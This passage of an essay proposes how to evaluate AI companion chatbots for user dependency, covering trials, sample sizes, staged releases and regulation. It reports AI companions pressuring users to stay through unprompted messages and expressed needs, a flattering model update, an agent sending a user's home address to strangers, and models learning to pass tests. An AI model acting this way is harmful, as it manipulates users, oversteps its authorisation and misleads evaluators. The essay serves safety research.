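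INTIMA's messages and CoMPASS's conversations are public, so other researchers can check the results, but companies can also train their models on this material. Morrin and colleagues warn that a test loses value once developers train on it, because a model can learn to pass without behaving better elsewhere. A simulated user is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of messages because its messages change each time, but a model could still learn to recognise a student who asks about an exam and declares a deep connection a few turns later. Evaluators could publish their method and some examples but keep the real test's personas and escalation rules private.

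## How to evaluate companions more capable than today's

A good study of dependency takes months, and companies change their chatbots faster than that. Kirk and colleagues ran their trials between April and June 2025, on an open model much smaller than the leading ones. Within two months of the last session, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default, and in February 2026 it retired GPT-4o. Jones (2026) reports in *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* that some users mourned it. A year-long study of those users' companions would have described a product that was no longer available.

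The delay matters most for null results. If a trial finds that a feature makes no difference, the finding applies to that feature as it worked in that model, and a better version might have an effect, whether beneficial or harmful. For example, Kirk and colleagues found no lasting gain in health after four weeks, but a companion that gave better advice might produce one.

### How fast the models are changing

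Kirk and colleagues also measured how much chatbots in general seek relationships with users. They gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

This trend converts only roughly into the doses used in the trial, because the two measurements used different prompts. In the team's tests, raising the dose by one unit raised the score by 2.39 points, so 0.95 points a year is about 0.4 units of dose a year. The median model released in 2025 matched a dose of +0.28. If the trend continued, the typical new model would pass +0.5, the dose at which engagement and attachment peaked, in about seven months, and +1 in less than two years.

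The trend may also stop. Claude models and GPT-5 kept fairly firm boundaries in the CoMPASS simulations. Other companies have a reason to limit warmth because users dislike too much of it, but they may limit it only near the level that creates the most attachment.

The scores describe a chatbot's manner in single replies, not its skill, which may grow separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by independent experts, cites a study in which each tenfold increase in training compute made models about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add less than 4 points. The review also cites evidence that training a model on whether it convinced people makes it more persuasive, so a company's choice of training target could matter as much as the size of its model. These studies measured changes of opinion, mostly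 after short exchanges, whereas a companion can talk with the same person for months.

### Two findings that may not last

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory hardly affected participants' attachment to the chatbot, even though they rated how well it remembered them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without it. This finding might not carry over to more capable companions. In the trial, GPT-4o summarised each conversation and the researchers added the summaries to the chatbot's instructions.

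However, there was little to remember, because the month's conversations totalled at most three hours and 20 minutes. Someone who spent 93 minutes a day on Character.AI would pass that total on the third day.

Clumsy use of memory may also please and annoy people in equal measure, leaving an average effect close to zero. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) described both successful continuity and old matters resurfacing when they didn't want them to. A model that was better at judging when to mention the past could provide the continuity without the unwelcome reminders. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it by comparing a companion that uses everything it remembers with one that is selective about when to bring up the past.

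Memory might also make a companion harder to leave without making each chat more enjoyable. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, found that memory gave the relationship a shared past and made the companion recognisable from one session to the next. It also made memory failures emotionally significant.

The other doubtful finding is people's aversion to very intense warmth. Kirk and colleagues compare it to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that people feel with robots that look almost human. In theory, that discomfort disappears once the likeness is good enough. The replies at the highest dose were still coherent, so garbled text doesn't explain the aversion. If people don't want a machine to declare strong feelings, the aversion should persist in better models. But if they disliked feelings that came too early or at the wrong moment, a more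 perceptive companion could be just as intense without putting them off.

The aversion to intense warmth is also an average across participants. Based on their answers about humanlike AI before the trials, 56% were "enthusiasts" and 44% were "sceptics". A company could adjust the warmth for each user, and then the average aversion would not protect users who want more warmth.

Other findings have held up through large changes in technology. *Before Bringing It Up* describes a month-long study by Bickmore and Picard, done long before large language models. In that study, deliberate relationship-building affected how much people liked and trusted a computer agent and whether they wanted to continue. Kirk and colleagues' results point the same way, so it is safer to base predictions on this basic effect than on the exact dose at which it peaks.

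### Voices, faces, unprompted messages and agents

A more engaging voice made no clear difference in Fang and colleagues' trial. OpenAI's logs showed more emotional use in voice conversations than in text, but people who want an emotional conversation may choose to speak. Neither result covers an agent with a lasting memory that users can phone at any hour.

There is less evidence about avatars. *If I Can See You* (2026) studied companions with a visible body, recruiting participants from Reddit's companion communities. Twelve participants called their companion a close friend and five described a romance. Since they were already close to their companions, the study can't show whether a visible body helps a bond form. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Meta and OpenAI encourage users to treat their agents like digital pets. Muse's mascot is a fuzzy, egg-shaped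 creature called Jolly, and one of the Dots has googly eyes and a bow tie. Nobody has shown that such designs make people more attached to an assistant that does tasks like sorting email.

Unprompted messages could matter more, because the user no longer decides whether to start a conversation. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that messaged them first. Some companions also expressed needs of their own, and one kept asking a woman to reassure it of her love. Participants felt pressure to protect the bond and to stay in the relationship or return to it. Because these accounts come from people who had such experiences, they don't show how common the pressure is. Kirk and colleagues' trial can't show this either, because its researchers set the schedule of conversations.

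Unprompted messages would also make return visits a worse measure of benefit. If a companion messages a user at 11 p.m. and the user replies, the company records another active day. A trial could randomly assign whether the companion may message first, then count only the visits that users begin themselves.

Agents that act for the user raise a different problem. Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, asked Muse to help sell some things on Facebook Marketplace, and it sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. According to Engadget, he had chosen "allow always" and wrongly expected the agent to check with him again. This could have happened without any attachment to Muse. But permanent permission removes the user's chance to reconsider before each action, and that would matter if the agent could also buy gifts, upgrades or another year's subscription. The *International AI Safety Report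 2026* warns that agents may pose greater risks of manipulation because they can research a person, buy things and contact other people.

Someone might also hesitate to end an unhealthy relationship with a companion if it were an agent that managed their calendar, bills and travel. But such an agent could also book a doctor's appointment or arrange dinner with friends, which a chatbot can only suggest. Both effects are plausible, but there is no good evidence for either. Many people may also never confide in these products. When OpenAI launched Dots, an analyst quoted in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* thought they were aimed mainly at professionals.

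### Building the version that would cause concern

Researchers have tried most parts of a better evaluation separately. To combine them, developers would first train a version of the companion, not intended for sale, to keep users coming back.

Testing only the planned product shows how it behaves now. Testing a version trained hard to retain users shows what the same technology could do if months of A/B tests, or a change of strategy, pushed it further towards retention. If that training doesn't make people more dependent, the milder pressure of ordinary product tests is less likely to. If it does, the company knows which behaviours to look for in later updates.

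Developers could build this version from old usage logs, much as Chai trained its filter on whether users kept talking, and not release it to the public. They would also need a control version trained the same amount on a neutral target, similar to the "cold" models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study of warmth.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies a similar principle to other dangers. Its evaluators try to give a model extra tools and computing power, so that the tests cover systems people will probably build with it later. Google DeepMind (2026) has also described a human study that measured how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily a model attempts it (propensity). The researchers recorded people's attitudes, then assigned them to a group without AI or to one of two groups with an AI steered explicitly or non-explicitly. Afterwards they measured attitudes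 again, tested behaviour and debriefed everyone. A companion trial also needs to distinguish what a model can do to people from what it tends to do.

### Changing one thing at a time

A new companion usually combines several changes, such as a better voice, a longer memory and a warmer manner. If users become more dependent on it, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Trials should therefore vary the features independently.

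One trial can test several features at once. Suppose researchers want to test voice, an avatar, memory and unprompted messages, each either on or off, which gives 16 combinations. If 3,000 participants are spread evenly across these, 1,500 have memory and 1,500 don't, and the same is true of the other three features, so everyone contributes to all four comparisons. Interactions between features are harder to detect, since finding one as large as a single feature's effect takes about four times as many people. They may matter, because in Kirk and colleagues' trial the signs of dependency were clearest when a relationship-seeking model was combined with an emotional topic.

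Researchers would need to test several levels of warmth, because its effects rose and then fell as warmth increased. They would also have to keep sycophancy constant across those levels, which Kirk and colleagues' steering did not do.

Measuring doses helps keep findings useful after the tested model is replaced. A finding about a dose of +0.5 can inform decisions about any model near that dose, while a finding about "ChatGPT in spring 2025" goes out of date when OpenAI replaces the model. Developers could place each new model on the scale within a day, as Kirk and colleagues did for 100 models, and run another human trial only when a model falls outside the tested range or has an untested feature. They would still have to repeat some trials on new models occasionally, in case the same score began to have different effects.

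### Simulations first, then supervised trials

Simulations should come before human trials because they are cheap and put nobody at risk. Evaluators can use them to reject a version that encourages self-harm or tells a lonely user to avoid friends, although simulations can't show that a companion makes anyone dependent. Giving the simulated user simulated friends would make the test more informative. For example, if a friend invites the user to dinner, evaluators can see whether the companion encourages the user to go.

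Morrin and colleagues recommend checking short tests against much longer conversations. They also suggest estimating how many turns pass before the first high-risk reply, using a method from medicine that estimates the time until an event. A change that delayed such replies from turn 5 to turn 50 would count as progress even if it didn't prevent them.

Versions that pass could go to volunteers in a supervised trial. Three outcomes matter most for dependency, and each needs a measure that doesn't rely on the chatbot's own logs alone:

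| Outcome | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting | Urge to continue after a chat, and unpaid use on days off | It rises while enjoyment or benefit falls |
| Human contact | Short daily reports of time spent with other people | It falls compared with a group that has no companion |
| Ease of stopping | A planned week without the companion | More people give in, or their distress doesn't fade |

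Morrin and colleagues suggest measuring several things soon after a conversation, including people's urge to continue, how certain they feel about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they are and how they slept that night.

A planned break from the companion would test dependency more directly than asking users about sadness. Guingrich and Graziano found that most of their participants stopped using Replika once payments ended, and a retention-optimised version should be tested the same way. The break would need to be long enough to distinguish a few days of missing the companion from lasting difficulty.

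Researchers should also measure how the relationship ends. Of the participants who said goodbye to Kirk and colleagues' coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the warmer versions. A very reserved companion may therefore be unpleasant to leave even if it doesn't encourage attachment. The chatbot also discussed with participants whether they would continue in the study, and the team will report separately on its influence. Those results could show whether a model can persuade people to come back.

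Kirk and colleagues' safeguards are a reasonable starting point. Two ethics processes approved the research. Participants could press a "Report Harm" button in any conversation to end the session and alert the team, and they received weekly debriefs and a longer one at the end. They used the button only for technical problems, and 93% said they enjoyed the study. A trial of a companion trained to retain users would need more safeguards, including follow-up after participants lost access to the companion and a clinician who could withdraw them from the trial.

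### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants depends mainly on how common the harm is. For two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly:

People per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares affected in each group. Kirk and colleagues' estimates imply that 20.8% of people with a relationship-avoiding model wanted the AI more while liking it less, against 25.2% with a relationship-seeking one. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment gives a much rarer outcome:

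| Change to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20.8% to 25.2% | about 1,430 |
| 0.15% to 0.30% | about 15,700 |
| 0.15% to 0.1875% | about 188,000 |

For the first comparison, a trial would have to recruit around 1,500 people per group, or a little more if 9% dropped out as in Kirk and colleagues' trial. That trial had about 800 people per group, so it had only about a 55% chance of detecting a difference of this size with a two-sided test. Detecting a doubling of a harm that affects 0.15% of people would take roughly 16,000 people per group, and detecting a 25% increase would take more than ten times as many. No supervised trial of companions has come close to recruiting that many people.

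Detection errors make this worse. In the earlier example, where nearly half of OpenAI's flagged users were false alarms, doubling the true cases would raise the flagged share only from 0.15% to 0.23%. Detecting that increase would take about 46,500 people per group.

Recruiting people at higher risk would allow a smaller trial. If 7.5% of the people who use ChatGPT as a companion were affected, as in an earlier example, about 275 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling. Researchers also have most reason to protect people at higher risk, so a trial might include ordinary companion users but exclude anyone in crisis.

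Showing that a companion is safe requires a larger trial than detecting a large harm. Suppose a company decides that its new version may not raise the 20.8% share by more than 2 percentage points. If the new version is no worse than the old one, a trial would need about 6,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise that large. A trial of 200 people that found no significant harm would rule out only much larger rises.

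### Limits in advance and a staged release

Before it sees the test results, the company should set written limits on harms such as lost human contact or difficulty stopping use. In April 2025, OpenAI released an overly flattering update after giving good A/B results more weight than testers' unease. With written limits, managers would have to break a rule openly to release a version that users liked but that failed the test.

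Companies sometimes hold back models for failing a standard. In September 2026 an OpenAI safety executive said the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, according to CBS News. A similar standard for users' relationships with companions would be harder to set because people disagree about how much reliance is too much, but a company has to make that judgement anyway when it decides what to release.

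A version that passes could then go to a small, randomly chosen group of users for several months while a comparison group keeps the old one. This is like an ordinary A/B test, except that the company would ask users about sleep and friendships as well as counting return visits, and would examine the heaviest users separately. A large company could easily run a trial too big for a university, since a group of 16,000 is about one in 75,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

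The company has to choose the comparison group at random, so it can't let enthusiasts try the new version first. If it releases an update to everybody at once, as OpenAI did in 2025, it loses the chance to find out what the update changed.

### Following people after release

Some harms are too rare or develop too slowly for a trial of practical size to detect. Finding them requires clinical surveillance of the kind Morrin and colleagues propose, with donated transcripts linked to health records.

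Morrin and colleagues also want this system to support experiments. Participants could volunteer for low-risk, supervised studies comparing, for example, different levels of sycophancy or different ways of ending a troubling conversation. Researchers would record whether the chatbot directed a person to help and whether the person then accepted it. To protect privacy, they would collect as little data as possible, keep names apart from transcripts and analyse it all in secure facilities.

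Donated transcripts would be more useful if they came with a record of which model version the person was using each day, which the year-long panels lacked. Labelling overreliance and harm separately, as Nguyen and colleagues did, would also help, because a user who relies heavily on a companion but is doing well would then not be counted as harmed.

Health records contain hospital admissions, prescriptions and self-harm, but they miss milder harms, such as a friendship that faded because someone stopped replying. Repeated surveys of a random sample would have to cover these, although people who answer surveys or donate transcripts will never be completely typical. The comparison group from the staged release would help with this, because people in both groups would have the same reasons to respond or drop out.

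### What companies and regulators require now

Current safety rules for the most advanced models treat manipulation as a serious risk, but they mostly mean something different from dependency.

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds beyond which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. One level, which the company calls exploratory, covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings. The company assesses a new model before its first external release, reviews the remaining risk if the model reaches a threshold, and may update its assessment after monitoring the released model.

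Much of that process would suit companions, but the threshold would rarely apply to them because it covers misuse that could cause large-scale harm. A companion that made 1 user in 500 withdraw from friends might never reach that threshold, and the harm would not involve misuse. The framework also has a lower tier for significant but less severe risks. So far, that tier covers weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not manipulation.

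Google DeepMind's rule for updates could also miss harmful changes. The company repeats the full assessment if a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if this could undermine the earlier case for its safety. An update that made a chatbot more flattering, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, might meet neither condition. Google DeepMind can also consider similar models already on the market when it judges how much risk a release adds. A companion developer using the same reasoning could excuse a clingy product because its rivals' products were just as clingy.

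The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter requires developers to assess four risks in every case, including harmful manipulation. They must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, then reduce and reassess any unacceptable risk until it is acceptable. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Dependency isn't one of the four, but a developer could include it among these other risks.

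The safety chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, so a companion app with its own small model could fall outside it. Apps built on a large developer's model may get more attention. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that a European Commission taskforce has discussed realistic tests for manipulation in chatbots, third-party apps and agents. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants at the same meeting considered combining companies' forecasts of when models will reach riskier levels of capability. These forecasts could give researchers time to design a trial before a feature is released.

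The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers dependency most directly, but it summarises evidence and sets no requirements. It calls the evidence on companions early and mixed, and finds no clear proof that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. It also explains that regulation is difficult because rules that limit manipulation may restrict useful emotional support, and because training a model to promote wellbeing requires someone to choose between what users want now and what they would want on reflection. The report's experts think the risk of manipulation could rise sharply through training and dependence, or level off because influence is harder outside the laboratory.

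### Objections

The effort put into these evaluations can grow with the evidence, which matters because the full effort would be large and the danger is speculative. A more capable companion might be a better friend, and an avatar or a longer memory might change nothing. Simulations cost little, and if a version trained for retention had no more effect on people than its control, there would be less reason to run larger trials. The same trials would also test for lasting benefits, which companies would presumably like to show.

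Giving volunteers a companion that was trained to be hard to leave is more troubling than testing a planned product on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that ethical concerns already make realistic studies of manipulation difficult. If a new version doubled the rate of a harm from 0.15% to 0.30%, there would be about 24 extra cases in a group of 16,000 people, but about 1.8 million if it were released to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. That difference justifies testing planned products on a small group first. It doesn't by itself justify giving people a version that nobody would sell, so that version should go only to low-risk volunteers, for a short time, after developers have used simulations to find and remove its worst behaviour.

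Making every update wait for a three-month trial would also delay benefits for people like Chris Smith, a trucking manager in Oklahoma. Jones describes how Smith used advice from a ChatGPT companion called Sol to improve his diet and pay off debt. Smith says it also made him a better partner to his girlfriend. Most updates wouldn't need a trial, since better mathematics or faster replies hardly affect the relationship. A company could require trials only for changes to warmth, memory, unprompted contact or the power to act, and could gradually release those changes to more users while the results came in.

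Smith's case also helps answer the charge of paternalism. He is fond of Sol and still talks to it, but he no longer takes it on dates and says his human relationship has improved. An evaluation that counted affection or hours of use as harm would fail a companion that he says has improved his life, while one that measured human contact and ease of stopping would probably pass it. Anderson and colleagues warn that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it. The limits should therefore apply mainly to what companies build, and leave adults free to form attachments they can end when they choose.

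The hardest problem is that companies would be evaluating their own products. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability, and a retention test would give a company even more reason to interpret results generously. Independent researchers avoid this conflict of interest but have less access to models. Kirk and colleagues worked at Oxford University, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations outside the large AI companies, and their method needed an open model. A company could supply its newest model to an outside team that would recruit the participants, assign them to groups, hold the data and publish the results. The company would have to agree to publication before seeing the results.
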